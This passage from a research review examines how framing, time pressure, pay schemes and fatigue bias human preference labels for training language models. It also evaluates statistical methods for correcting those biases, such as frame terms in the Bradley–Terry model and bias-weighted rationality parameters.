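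*The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) tests "bias-aware prompting", which warns an AI judge about a specific bias before it evaluates anything. The test for confidence bias pairs wrong answers in definite language with correct answers in hesitant language. A project could give the same pairs to human labellers, with and without a warning. It would also need pairs in which the correct answer is the confident one, because otherwise a labeller could score well by always choosing the more hesitant answer.

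Results for AI judges suggest that warning labellers about framing could also make them worse at judging quality. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, found that telling AI judges to ignore cues such as citation formatting and source labels can suppress the bias but leave the judges less able to tell good answers from bad ones. Some judges then declared ties between answers that humans had confirmed to be different in quality. A warned labeller might likewise discount a confident tone, decide that two answers are equally good, and miss a real difference in accuracy. If a test measured only the reduction in bias, the warning would appear to have worked.

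## What changes when evaluators are fast, paid and repeat the task

Framing warnings have not been tested directly on people who label language-model outputs, so predictions about how well they would work have to come from studies of students, shoppers and online workers. Labellers work for pay, often under pressure to be quick, and judge long series of similar items. Any of these conditions could change how well a warning works.

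### When workers' own opinions influence their labels

The closest research on paid labellers is about their opinions. *LimitBias! Measuring Worker Biases in the Crowdsourced Collection of Subjective Judgments*, by Hube, Fetahu and Gadiraju, describes a way to measure how far crowd workers' opinions influence their labels. Workers read statements on ten controversial topics, such as abortion and capital punishment, with two for each side of each topic. They label each statement "biased" or "neutral", following a guideline with examples of both. Then they rate how much they agree with a main statement on each topic, such as "Abortion should be legal". If workers tend to label statements they agree with as neutral, their opinions have influenced the labels despite the guideline.

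*How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* (2023) reports a 2019 study by the same researchers in which workers with strong opinions produced biased labels. This was true of experienced workers too. The researchers also found that making workers aware of the influence of their opinions can reduce this bias.

Opinion bias differs from a framing effect because it comes from the person judging. Two workers can err in opposite directions on the same statement, whereas a frame tends to push most people the same way. Opinion bias is also easier to correct. Someone who opposes abortion knows which side that opinion favours, so they can work out which way to adjust, but a labeller who prefers an answer partly for its tone may not know that tone played any part. Success against opinion bias is therefore only weak evidence that a warning about framing would work.

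The result for experienced workers is more worrying because it suggests that practice alone does not teach people to keep irrelevant influences out of their labels. *Can Experience be Trusted?* describes the option of giving more weight to a crowd's more experienced judges. A project should check that these judges are less biased before doing so.

### Time limits

*Thinking Fast Increases Framing Effects in Risky Decision-making* (Guo, Trueblood and Diederich, 2016) tested whether people are more susceptible to framing when they hurry. In the first experiment, 195 students made 320 choices about imaginary money. A student might receive $78 and choose between a sure option and a 26% chance of keeping it all. The sure option was worded as either "Keep $20" or "Lose $58", both of which left the student with $20. Students had one second to choose in one half of the session and unlimited time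 in the other.

| Time allowed | Chose the gamble, "keep" | Chose the gamble, "lose" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 40% | 59% | 19 points |
| One second | 31% | 65% | 34 points |

The gap nearly doubled, but the two halves also differed in their instructions and feedback. Without a time limit, most students were told to maximise their money, and they saw their earnings after every choice. Under the limit, they were told to respond quickly and received a message only if they were too slow. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, note that several other experiments gave the same feedback in both conditions and still found larger framing effects under time pressure.

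Time pressure had different effects in other experiments. Guo and colleagues cite a 1993 study by Svenson and Benson in which a 40-second limit reduced framing effects, including in the disease problem. *Tempus Fugit* reports that time pressure did not change people's attitude to risky gains but made them avoid risky losses more, whereas Guo's students gambled more on losses when they hurried. *Individual differences moderate effects in an Unusual Disease paradigm* (Wyszynski and Diederich, 2022) found that framing effects in a version of the disease problem depended on people's styles of thinking and risk-taking, so an average can hide labellers who are much more affected than others.

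The usual explanation for the larger effect under time pressure is that framing works on a fast, emotional system, and hurrying leaves no time for slower reasoning to correct it. Roberts and colleagues offer another explanation, that people have to look at information before they can use it, and looking takes time. They repeated Guo's experiment with 40 students while tracking their eye movements. The one-second limit made students more likely to look first at cues that predicted a reward, and they often chose before looking at everything else. Together, these changes made the framing effect larger.

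Which of these explanations is correct affects whether a warning about tone would help hurried labellers. It might help them resist a quick emotional reaction if that is the problem, but it would not give them the information they missed if they have not read the relevant part of the answer.

### How long a comparison takes

Guo's one-second limit is too short to represent the labelling of text. Even without a limit, Guo's students averaged only 2.1 seconds per choice, whereas the paid readers in Haverals and Martin's experiment took 90 to 116 seconds to compare two short literary texts. Svenson and Benson's 40-second limit is closer to this, and in their study time pressure made framing effects smaller. Guo's result therefore does not show that quick labelling must double the influence of wording.

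The incomplete search may carry over to these evaluators. Two answers of 200 words each take about 100 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. A labeller who spends 40 seconds on them has to skip more than half the text, and will probably look at the openings, headings and bold type. Suppose one answer opens confidently but makes a serious error in its last paragraph, while the other opens hesitantly but is correct throughout. The hurried labeller notices the difference in tone but misses the error. A project could test for this by moving the error from the end of the answer to the beginning and measuring whether the preference for confident answers shrinks.

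Making workers slow down does not guarantee better judgements. Duan, Ho and Yin (2022), in *The Influences of Task Design on Crowdsourced Judgement*, asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate how likely 32 criminal defendants were to reoffend within two years. Each worker saw six facts about a defendant, including race, age and current charge. A control group gave one estimate per defendant. Six other groups had an extra step:

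| Extra step | What workers did or saw |
|---|---|
| Rethink | Spent at least 15 more seconds on the case, then gave a final estimate |
| Competing hypothesis | Looked for facts that supported the opposite conclusion, then gave a final estimate |
| Counterfactual | Judged an otherwise identical defendant of the other race, then gave a final estimate |
| Peer feedback | Saw how earlier workers had judged the defendant, then gave a final estimate |
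| Model feedback | Saw a prediction from a model designed to treat both races alike, then gave a final estimate |
| True outcome | Learned, after estimating, whether the defendant had reoffended |

The researchers found little evidence that any of these steps significantly changed the quality of the estimates, but the steps did change how strict people were, meaning how high they put the risk. An extra 15 seconds can therefore change labels without improving them, so a change in answers doesn't show that a debiasing measure worked.

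Six facts may not be enough to predict reoffending well, in which case more thought would not have helped much. The experiment also did not vary the wording, so it does not show whether the pause would have reduced a framing effect. The steps generally had stronger effects on workers who scored well on a test of whether people check their first intuition. A prompt to reflect may therefore be least effective for labellers who tend to accept their first intuition.

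### Raising the stakes

If hurried workers make careless judgements because little depends on them, a project could pay more for good judgements. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. Some had no financial incentive, some could earn an ordinary laboratory payment, and some could earn more than a month's income. The very high stakes made people spend about 40% longer on their answers but improved the answers only slightly or not at all. The study covered four biases, including anchoring but not framing. Anchoring also persisted when Wilson and colleagues offered students dinner for two as an incentive.

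There is some evidence on whether money changes framing effects. Guo and colleagues cite earlier research that found no difference in framing effects between hypothetical and real choices, and in their own experiments time pressure increased the effect in both. But the sure option and the gamble had the same expected value, so students could not earn more on average by resisting the frame.

When two answers in preference labelling are nearly equal in quality, a single wrong choice does little harm to the labeller or the project. But thousands of wrong choices biased in the same direction do cause harm, and no individual labeller sees the pattern.

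### Paying for accuracy without an answer key

A project can pay a bonus for accuracy only if someone knows the right answer. Bo and colleagues could offer one because their logic questions and bean counts had correct answers. A project that asks which of two condolence messages is kinder has no answer key. It could mix in some comparisons with an obvious winner and pay labellers for getting those right, but labellers can pass easy checks and still be swayed by the wording on hard cases.

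Projects can also pay labellers for agreeing with one another, but this can reward the framing effect itself. Suppose two answers, A and B, are equally good, and a flattering description of A leads 60% of labellers to pick it. A labeller who picks A will agree with a randomly chosen colleague 60% of the time, and one who picks B only 40% of the time, so anyone who wants the bonus should pick A. If enough of them do, agreement rises and the labels get worse, while the project's quality checks show an improvement.

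Projects can also pay for signs of effort. In *A Checklist to Combat Cognitive Biases in Crowdsourcing*, Draws, Rieger and colleagues paid workers $2 to label the viewpoints of search results, plus $0.50 if they opened at least half of the links and passed two attention checks. The bonus doesn't favour a particular answer. It rewards opening links, which careful workers would do anyway, but a worker can open a link without reading the page.

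Payment per item works against all of these incentives because it rewards speed. Hosking and colleagues paid crowd workers £0.60 for each pair of answers. At two minutes per pair, a worker earns £18 an hour. Spending another two minutes on each pair to check a claim on Wikipedia cuts that to £9. Labellers who take the time to follow a warning to look past a confident tone therefore earn less. Hourly pay removes this penalty, unless the project also sets a target for the number of items per hour.

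This could explain why a warning that works on students fails on labellers who understand it equally well. Cheng and Wu found that a weak warning helped only shoppers who cared about their purchase. A labeller may care about doing good work but be unable to afford the time it takes. Nobody seems to have tested the same framing warning under both per-item and hourly pay.

### Does a warning last for a thousand items?

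Most experiments on warnings in other fields involved few judgements. In a labelling project, a person might read a warning on Monday and still be comparing answers on Friday.

Thomas and Millar's "scientist" instruction seemed to keep working for much of a long session, and in Vicente and Matute's first experiment the benefit of knowing the AI's error rate had not worn off in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Repetition alone did not remove the framing effect in Guo's students, who still showed a 19-point gap over a long series of untimed choices in which they saw each pair of options in both frames. None of these experiments traced how a warning's effect changed over hundreds of items, and research shows that the effect of training can last for weeks on some biases but not on framing.

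A short experiment could greatly overstate a warning's value if people get used to the warning. As an invented example, suppose a warning initially removes 5 points of a 10-point framing gap, and this benefit halves with every 100 items. The average benefit would be about 4.7 points over the 20 items of a typical experiment, but only 0.7 points over the 1,000 items of a typical dataset.

Repeating the warning might restore its effect, or people might learn to click past it. A tired labeller may also remember the warning but lack the energy to act on it. Draws and colleagues suggest that workers may perform worse late in a task if they don't know at the start how long it will take, which a project can prevent by telling them.

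Long series of choices make habituation a concern, but they also make it fairly easy to measure. Roberts and colleagues calculated that 40 students would give them a 98% chance of detecting the effect of a time limit on the framing gap, because each student made 288 relevant choices. A study of warnings would need more people, since researchers can switch a time limit on and off but cannot make someone forget a warning. Having hundreds of choices per labeller would still help. Researchers could randomize when each labeller first sees the warning and whether it appears again, then compare the framing gap early and late in the week.

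### Labellers under strain

Tiredness might affect people's labels, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that psychological strain might too. Some labellers read about abuse, violence or self-harm, either during preference labelling or in other work for the same contractor. The paper hypothesises that sustained strain makes people favour replies that validate the user's feelings immediately and delay practical advice.

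The argument for why this would matter uses a simple formula:

average preference = p₀ + fδ

Here p₀ is the share of labellers who would pick a reply under normal conditions, f is the share of labels from people under strain, and δ is how much strain changes their preference. If p₀ is 50%, f is 20% and δ is 15 percentage points, the average rises to 53%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the extra 3 points.

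In the Bradley–Terry model with b = 1, a 53% preference for one of two equally good replies corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.53/0.47), or about 0.12. Further training can enlarge the effect. Developers usually penalise the model for moving too far from its original behaviour, and the paper calls the strength of this penalty λ. In the ideal case, a reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the favoured reply over the other by exp(0.12/λ), which is 1.13 at λ = 1 and 3.3 at λ = 0.1. The calculation does not depend on strain, so any framing effect that moves the average preference from 50% to 53% would have the same consequences.

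Shared working conditions also make the shift harder to detect. If labellers in the same office tend to err together, each additional person provides less new information. The paper uses a standard correction for this:

effective number of labellers = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

N is the total number of labellers, n is the number in each group and ρ measures how similar the answers are within a group. With 1,000 labellers in groups of 200 and ρ = 0.1, the effective number of labellers is 48. The typical chance error in a 50% share is about 7 points, compared with 1.6 for 1,000 independent labellers, so a project could easily overlook a systematic shift of 3 points.

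All of these values are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk did not measure strain, its effect on preferences or the similarity of labellers' answers. They acknowledge that the public evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, with little from preference labelling.

They propose auditing finished models with 200 prompts, 50 each on trauma, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Each model would answer every prompt at least five times, and software would measure features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings and its ratio of validation to advice. If the hypothesis is right, these features will be strongest on distressing prompts. A general drive towards friendliness would instead make replies warmer on every topic.

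That comparison seems too easy to pass, because a rested labeller may also think that a grieving person deserves more sympathy than someone asking for a train timetable. A model trained on sound labels could therefore show the predicted pattern. The planned pilot study would compare three successive versions of an open model, Tulu 3 8B, but GPT-4o supplied the preference ratings for comparisons newly generated for its training. The pilot can therefore test whether the measurements work, which is its purpose, but not whether strained human labellers caused any effect.

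The paper also makes a more informative prediction, that if strain changes preferences, labellers should increasingly favour validating replies as they see more distressing material. Testing this requires records that companies keep private. A company could assign comparisons in random order and check whether the same person's choices drift during a shift. If it also assigned frames at random, it could use the same records to check whether wording influences tired people more.

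### Working alongside another person

A labelling project could make workers answerable to someone instead of warning them. In *PairWise*, Thebault-Spieker, Venkatagiri and colleagues (2019) designed a system to do this for political posts. It draws on psychological research suggesting that accountability may reduce bias if people know who they answer to and accept that person's right to hold them to account. Crowd workers normally have no such relationship, because they work separately and never see one another's answers.

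PairWise has two workers assess the same post at the same time. Each decides whether the post is political, selects the guidelines that support the decision and writes a reason. Each can see the other's mouse movements and answers in real time, and a profile that may show the other's political affiliation. When both have finished, they move to the next post.

The researchers planned to compare three such social arrangements with a non-social measure based on the 2019 work on opinion bias, using political advertisements with known labels. They also planned to vary whether workers saw each other's political orientation or remained anonymous. The paper describes an experiment still in progress, so it gives a reason to test accountability but no evidence that it works.

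If this design is used for preference labelling, someone who can see a colleague's answer may copy it or avoid an opinion that the colleague would dislike. Draws and colleagues list exposure to other people's evaluations as a separate source of bias. Copying also makes the labels less informative. By the formula above, a project that pays for two labels with a correlation of 0.5 gets the equivalent of about 1.3 independent ones.

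A safer version would have labellers give their answers privately and then explain a random sample to a reviewer. Labellers would then expect to give reasons, and in the study by Kim and colleagues this expectation removed the difference in framing effects between older and younger adults. The reviewer would need to avoid revealing a favourite answer, or labellers might learn to please the reviewer. Accountability is less likely to help when the labeller and reviewer share a bias. If a confident tone impresses them both, the reviewer will accept the labeller's reasons.

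### A checklist for the people who design the task

Draws and colleagues put the responsibility on the designers instead. Their checklist, adapted from one for business decisions, has twelve questions to ask before collecting labels:

| Possible bias | What the designer should ask |
|---|---|
| Self-interest | Do workers gain from giving a particular answer, or from making little effort? |
| Affect | Could liking an item influence the label? |
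| Groupthink | Can workers see what other people thought? |
| Salience | Could something eye-catching but irrelevant influence them? |
| Confirmation | Do workers have preconceptions about the items? |
| Availability | Might the items bring stereotypes to mind? |
| Anchoring | Could an earlier item or answer become a reference point? |
| Halo effect | Could irrelevant information influence the judgement? |
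| Sunk cost | Do workers know how long the task will take? |
| Overconfidence | Might workers overestimate their ability? |
| Disaster neglect | Do workers know the consequences of doing the task badly? |
| Loss aversion | Might workers fear that they won't receive fair pay? |

The list does not include framing. Its question about salience covers part of the problem, since eye-catching features include capital letters and, by extension, bold text. A project concerned with framing would need to add a question such as "Would the answer change if we described this item differently?"

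The researchers tried the checklist on their own task. In a pilot, 109 workers rated whether search results supported or opposed zoos or social networking sites. The workers agreed poorly, with a reliability score of 0.21 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Workers who favoured one side tended to rate the results as more favourable to that side (correlation 0.27). A worker's first rating also predicted the average of their later ratings (correlation 0.31), which the researchers took as a sign of anchoring.

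They then removed the search results that took no clear position, accepted only workers with better records and recruited from more countries. With 56 workers and nine topics, reliability rose to 0.79 and both correlations fell close to zero (−0.07 and 0.04).

The improvement in agreement is large, but it does not show that the workers became less biased. The researchers changed the items and the workers together, so either could be responsible. The original correlations may also have had causes other than anchoring. For example, if the results about zoos were generally more favourable than those about social networks, a worker's first and later ratings would be related anyway. The statistical evidence that the biases had disappeared was also weak, because the second set of ratings was only about two to three times as likely if there was no bias as if there was some.

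Dropping ambiguous items from preference labelling would be a serious loss. Wording has the most influence on close comparisons, but in Wu's experiments these comparisons also provided much of what the reward model learned. A project that kept only the obvious comparisons would have consistent labels, but its reward model would have little guidance on hard cases. Better workers and clearer questions are more promising, though their effect on framing needs to be tested separately.

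The checklist may still be useful because designers often overlook these problems. Three of the researchers reviewed 27 crowdsourcing papers from 2018 to 2020. They judged that salience could have affected the labels in 93% of them, anchoring in 81% and the halo effect in 78%. Only eight papers discussed the influence of any cognitive bias. The percentages measure how often the task's design made a bias possible, not how often one occurred.

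### Reasons to expect more from paid labellers

Paid workers can still respond to warnings. Baumer and colleagues' short explanation nearly eliminated the framing effect among conservative crowd workers, and a general warning probably helped Vicente and Matute's online workers a little. Neither group had an obvious financial reason to take the message seriously.

Professional labellers may also develop skills that one-time participants lack. After seeing hundreds of confident answers, they may learn that many contain errors. People who knew basketball well were less affected by how a player's record was framed, and the experts in *Feedback Forensics* favoured confidence and length less than non-experts did. Knowledge can change ratings in other ways too. *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence* cites a study in which 39 crowd workers and 72 scholars gave significantly different ratings of how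 closely pairs of concepts were related.

But these experts knew the subject, which is different from having labelled many items. Labellers learn that a confident answer was wrong only if they check it or somebody tells them. Without that feedback, someone can label for years and become faster and more self-assured without becoming less susceptible to tone. The 2019 result on experienced crowd workers is consistent with this concern. A project could provide the feedback by including answers whose errors are known, as long as the confident answer is right as often as it is wrong.

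Of the conditions in the table below, the lack of a way to check answers may be the hardest to overcome. Project staff can allow more time, pay by the hour or repeat a warning, but they can't always tell which answer was better. In the experiments with the smallest remaining framing gaps, people made few judgements or worked on a problem whose answer they could calculate. None of these experiments combined a framing warning with paid work, a long series of items and answers that nobody could verify.

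| Setting | Time and repetition | Stakes | Way to check an answer | Information about the bias's direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students playing auditors (Septiari and Goedono) | One case, revised once | Imaginary risk of a lawsuit | None during the task | The strong warning implied it |
| Climate survey (Baumer and colleagues) | One short survey | $0.65 | None | None |
| Bets with the "scientist" instruction (Thomas and Millar) | 48 bets, about 22 seconds each | Imaginary money | Calculate the expected value | None |
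| Tissue samples online (Vicente and Matute) | 85 judgements, under 10 seconds each | About £1.30 in total | Compare the dark and light cells | None about which samples the AI got wrong |
| Timed gambles (Guo and colleagues) | 320 choices, averaging 0.6 or 2.1 seconds | Course credit and imaginary money | Calculate the expected value | None, and no warning |
| Reoffending estimates (Duan and colleagues) | 32 cases, with a 15-second pause in one version | Pay with a possible bonus | True outcome, in one version | None, and no framing warning |
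| Preference labelling | Often hundreds or thousands of comparisons | Usually pay per item or per hour | Often none | Usually unknown, and may differ between items |

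## Correcting the labels instead of the labeller

A labelling project can reduce framing effects in its data without making its labellers immune to them. It can collect labels so that the effects cancel out or researchers can subtract them. Labellers then don't have to remember a warning about framing over a thousand comparisons.

### Adding a frame to the choice model

The Bradley–Terry formula predicts a labeller's choice from the difference between two reward scores. One extra term makes room for the frame:

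P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d + f)))

Here d is the true preference for answer A, and f is how much the frame shifts labellers towards A. Both are in log-odds, where 0 means an even split and positive numbers favour A. Suppose d is 0.4, so that 59.9% of labellers would choose A without a frame. A flattering description attached to A gives f = +0.8, and the same description attached to B gives f = −0.8. The table shows how often labellers choose A, with and without a warning that halves f.

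| Labels used | A's share, no warning | A's share, warning halves f |
|---|---|---|
| Description on A only | 76.9% | 69.0% |
| Description on B only | 40.1% | 50.0% |
| Both frames, pooled equally | 58.5% | 59.5% |
| Both frames, with f fitted | 59.9% | 59.9% |

If a project collects labels only with the description on B, its reward model will learn that B is better, which reverses the true preference. The warning reduces the error but still leaves a tie. Counterbalancing without the warning comes within 1.4 percentage points of the true preference.

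The pooled figure is slightly too low because the description shifts A's log-odds by the same amount in both frames, but not its percentage. The description raises A's percentage by 17 points in one frame and lowers it by nearly 20 in the other. Fitting f removes this error. The log-odds in the two frames are 1.2 and −0.4, so the true preference is half their sum, 0.4, and the effect of the frame is half their difference, 0.8.

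This correction needs few extra labels. With 100 labels in each frame, the typical chance error in d is about 0.16, compared with 0.14 for 200 labels from people who saw no frame, so about 18% more labels would make up the difference. Testing whether a warning halves a framing effect would take far more labels. A project with one or two labels per pair would have to estimate a single f across many pairs, which assumes that the description has about the same effect on every pair.

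### What the correction assumes

To counterbalance a frame, a project team has to know which version each labeller saw, be able to swap it, and collect labels under both versions, with the versions preferably assigned at random. This is possible for the order of two answers and for a model name or description attached to an answer, though removing a description that serves no purpose is simpler. Counterbalancing is most useful for features that cannot be removed, such as order.

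The calculation also assumes that the two frames shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. This is plausible when the same description moves from A to B, but two wordings of a question need not have equal and opposite effects. If the true log-odds are 0.4, and one wording adds 1.2 while the other subtracts 0.4, the measured log-odds are 1.6 and 0. Their midpoint is 0.8, twice the true preference.

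Differences between labellers cause a further error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that pooling evaluators' comparisons does not recover a neutral human preference, because the score depends on whom the project sampled and how it combined their answers. Suppose half the labellers ignore the description and the other half respond to it twice as strongly as before. Fitting one f to all of them gives a preference of 0.35 instead of 0.4, even though everyone has the same true preference.

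Giving both answers the same flattering description may also shift people's choices. *Frame-Dependent Random Utility* (Cheung and Masatlioglu, 2025) proposes a model in which a frame adds to an option's weight. If A has a weight of 6 and B a weight of 4, people choose A 60% of the time. If a "recommended" badge adds 10 to each, A has 16 of the total weight of 30, and its share falls to 53%. In the model with f, equal pushes on both answers would cancel and leave the share at 60%. A project could find out which model fits better by collecting some comparisons without badges.

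Data can also show that neither simple model is adequate. In an invented example from Cheung and Masatlioglu, 70% of people choose product a when no product has a badge, 45% when only b or only c has one, and 10% when both do. Each badge alone lowers the share choosing a by 25 percentage points. If each badge only raised the value of its own product, the two together could lower that share by at most 50 points, leaving at least 20%. A result of 10% would mean that the badges reinforce each other, so researchers could not correct for them separately.

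### How much the data show without a full model

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) ask what researchers can learn from two frames under weaker assumptions. They assume that people are randomly assigned to frames, that the frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction, and that people who would choose the same option in both frames prefer that option. Their method works even if each person sees only one frame.

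In the worked example, 40% of labellers choose A even when the description flatters B, and 23% choose B even when it flatters A. Nearly two-thirds of these unaffected labellers prefer A. The remaining 37% choose whichever answer has the flattering description, so their preferences can't be inferred from their choices. The share of all labellers who prefer A could therefore be anywhere from 40% to 77%. The figure of 59.9% depends on the formula's assumptions about the 37% as well as on the data.

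Combining this method with a warning could violate the assumption that the frame pushes everyone the same way, because a labeller who overcorrects will choose A only when the description favours B. Goldin and Reck call such people frame-defiers, and show that if there are enough of them, a majority can choose one option in both frames even though most people prefer the other.

Warning a random half of the labellers might also help. Goldin and Reck suggest using anything that changes how susceptible people are to a frame without changing what they prefer. In the worked example, halving f makes another 18% of labellers consistent, and 56% of these prefer A. That is some evidence about what the more susceptible labellers want. This approach fails if the warning changes people's opinions, as the explanation in the climate survey may have done.

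### When the frame is the answer's own wording

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. A project can move a description from A to B, but it cannot move A's confident tone to B without rewriting both answers. It can therefore estimate only the sum of the true preference, d, and the push, f, from the labels. If the more confident answer wins 77% of the time, that sum is about 1.2. The true preference could be 0.4 with a push of 0.8, or 1.2 with no push. It could also be −0.4 with a push of 1.6, which would mean the less confident answer is better.

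Rewriting does not solve this, because there is often no neutral version that people would agree on. "The bridge is safe" and "The bridge is probably safe" make different claims. Which wording is right depends on how strong the evidence is, and that is part of what the labeller has to judge.

Flattery raises the same problem. A project could delete "What a great question" from an answer and lose nothing. But if a user asks whether a poem is good, praise or criticism is the substance of the answer, and writing a neutral version would require judging the poem. Developers may also want labellers to judge tone, since users will read the answer in that tone. Subtracting the whole effect of tone would then discard a preference that the model ought to learn.

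Researchers can still estimate how strongly confidence predicts choices across many answers, much as Zilinskas and colleagues did for bold text. But if confident answers are also more accurate on average, the estimated bias will include some of the effect of accuracy. To separate the two effects, researchers need answers whose accuracy someone has checked.

### Giving suspect labels less weight

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, try to correct labels without collecting a second version of each comparison. They use the number b in the Bradley–Terry formula, often called the rationality parameter, which sets how closely choices follow the reward scores. Developers normally use the same b for every label. Horter and colleagues lower it for labels that an AI judge considers likely to reflect a cognitive bias:

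b = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

D is the judge's estimate, from 0 to 1, that the labeller's choice reflects a bias. The threshold θ is the value of D at which b falls to a half, and k sets how sharply b falls. In the larger experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30, so b is about 0.95 when D is 0.3 and about 0.05 when D is 0.5. With a drop this steep, the method comes close to keeping some labels and dropping others.

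When two answers have equal scores, a label changes the reward model in proportion to its b. Suppose three labels favour a biased answer and one favours the correct answer. If every label has b = 1, the biased answer wins three to one. If the biased labels have D = 0.5 and the correct one has D = 0.3, the correct label outweighs the other three combined by almost seven to one. Lowering b equally for every label would not help, because the biased answer would keep its three-to-one advantage.

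D has to describe the labeller's choice as well as the situation, because someone may choose well on a question that misleads most people, and that label is especially valuable. When the researchers based b only on how misleading the question was, the trained model gave the correct answer 9.4% of the time, no better than the 9.9% with a fixed b. Basing b on the chosen answer raised this to 54.6%.

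This method makes a biased label count for less, whereas a frame term estimates the direction and size of the framing effect and subtracts it. The label still counts in favour of the answer the labeller chose, so if every label on a pair is biased in the same direction, no positive b can make the pair favour the other answer.

### The experiments with simulated labellers

Horter and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice questions from two datasets. BRU has 205 questions on eight biases, including anchoring and the sunk cost fallacy but not framing. CogBias has about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases. The researchers reduced each question to a choice between a correct answer and a biased one, then created labels that usually favoured the biased answer, without using human labellers.

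They trained reward models on these labels, used the reward models to train Mistral 7B, a language model, and counted how often it chose the correct answer. Before this training, it answered 42.4% of the CogBias questions correctly.

| Correct to biased labels | Correct answers, fixed b = 1 | Correct answers, varying b |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

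Other fixed values of b, and random ones, did about as badly as b = 1. A second language model, Qwen3 8B, improved from 45.8% before training to 60.0% after training with a varying b. On TruthfulQA, a test of general truthfulness, Mistral's score fell by half a percentage point, which was not significant.

The fixed-b results also show that ordinary RLHF can greatly amplify a bias. A quarter of the training labels favoured the correct answer, but the model chose it less than 2% of the time, because training rewarded it for choosing whichever answer scored higher.

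On BRU, the varying b gave 49.2% correct answers, compared with 9% to 10% for the fixed values. But the test had only 21 questions, and the result was not significantly better than the untrained model's. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would also get about half of them right.

### If the bias detector is wrong

The method's success depends on the AI judge. For BRU, the researchers used ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking, which identified the more biased answer in 98% of pairs. For CogBias, they used a much smaller model, Mistral 7B Instruct, and showed it each pair in both orders to cancel any preference for the first or second answer. For some biases, its scores tended to rank the two answers the wrong way round, so the researchers used 20 annotated examples per bias to decide which scores to reverse. After this correction, the judge was right on 82.2% of pairs.

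That average covers large differences between biases. On the 21 biases where the judge was right more than 85% of the time, the varying b raised the share of correct answers by more than 80 percentage points over a fixed b. On the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, the gain was at most 1 point. Horter and colleagues find it reassuring that poor judges did not make performance worse, but the model was already right less than 2% of the time overall with a fixed b, so it had little room to get worse.

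They also added random noise to the judge's scores until its accuracy fell from 83% to 57%. At every noise level, correct judgements changed b more on average than wrong ones did, 1.84 times as much without noise and 1.12 times as much with the most noise. The researchers conclude that the method tolerates noise fairly well. But a ratio above 1 does not guarantee success, because when biased labels outnumber correct ones by three to one, the change in b also has to overcome that majority. They did not retrain a model with the noisier scores to see whether it would.

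A consistent error would be worse than noise. Suppose a pair has one label favouring each answer, so ordinary training would treat the answers as tied. If the judge mistakes a confident tone for sound reasoning, it might give D = 0.3 to the label favouring the confident wrong answer and D = 0.5 to the other. The wrong label would then have 20 times the influence of the correct one. The calibration step could catch this error, but only if someone provides examples with known answers.

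AI judges are an obvious source of such errors, since source labels can affect their choices more than people's. Language models can also answer differently when a question is reworded without changing its meaning. *DEFRAME* (Lim, Kim and Whang, 2026) tested eight small and medium-sized models on questions about stereotypes that gave too little information to answer, so "unknown" was correct. Negative wordings produced about twice as much bias as positive ones. Existing instructions for reducing bias often lowered average bias without closing the gap between wordings, so a detector with good average accuracy could still fail on one of the wordings.

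Lim and colleagues had the model consider the opposite wording, write guidelines for a fair answer and then revise its first answer. This cut the gap in bias between the two wordings by 92% on average, but overall bias also fell by 93%, which left little room for a gap. The same procedure might help less with a judge that has to choose between two answers and cannot say "unknown".

Horter's experiments also leave open whether the human labels are needed at all. In these datasets, one answer in each pair is correct and the other is biased, so a judge that spots the biased answer has also found the correct one. A developer could let the judge choose directly, and on CogBias it was right more often (82.2% of validation pairs) than the model trained with its help (67.6% of test questions). But in preference labelling there may be no correct answer, and a judge that discounts people's choices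 may replace their preferences with its own. Horter and colleagues acknowledge this risk of paternalism. They defend the method by saying it applies only where long-running research shows that people reason poorly, but a labeller's liking for a warm or confident reply is often not that kind of mistake.

### Dropping inconsistent labellers

A simpler approach is to show labellers the same comparison in both frames and keep only the labellers who choose the same answer both times. Ghafouri and colleagues found that filtering by a different measure of consistency changed many verdicts of harm, but the new verdicts are not necessarily better.

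In the worked example, filtering overstates the preference for A. If each labeller has a stable preference, 63% choose consistently, and 63.4% of these choose A. This gives log-odds of 0.55, compared with a true value of 0.4. The error can be larger if labellers are also inconsistent for reasons unrelated to the frame. If every choice is a fresh draw with the probabilities in the first table, only 45% of labellers choose consistently, and 69% of these choose A. This gives log-odds of 0.8, twice the true value.

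Filtering exaggerates the preference because a frame most easily sways people who find the two answers almost equally good. Their uncertainty is legitimate, and a reward model needs that information to learn that the comparison is close. Counting each inconsistent labeller as half a vote for A and half a vote for B would keep it and give A 58.5%, the same as pooling the frames.

Filtering may be justified if the people swayed by framing have no real preference, as with Ghafouri's non-attitudes. Goldin and Reck compare this to a referendum whose result depends on the wording of the question. Splitting voters evenly between two wordings pulls the result towards 50%, which could defeat a proposal that needs a supermajority, so the best guide may be the choices of voters who would answer the same way under either wording. But consistent people may want different things from the rest. In Goldin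 and Reck's study of enrolment in a workplace pension, employees' sensitivity to the default was strongly related to whether they preferred to enrol.

A project could limit the damage by filtering individual answers instead of people, or by checking whether the labellers it drops have different tastes from those it keeps. Both require repeated comparisons, which take time that labellers could spend on new ones.

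### Changing the task or instructing the person

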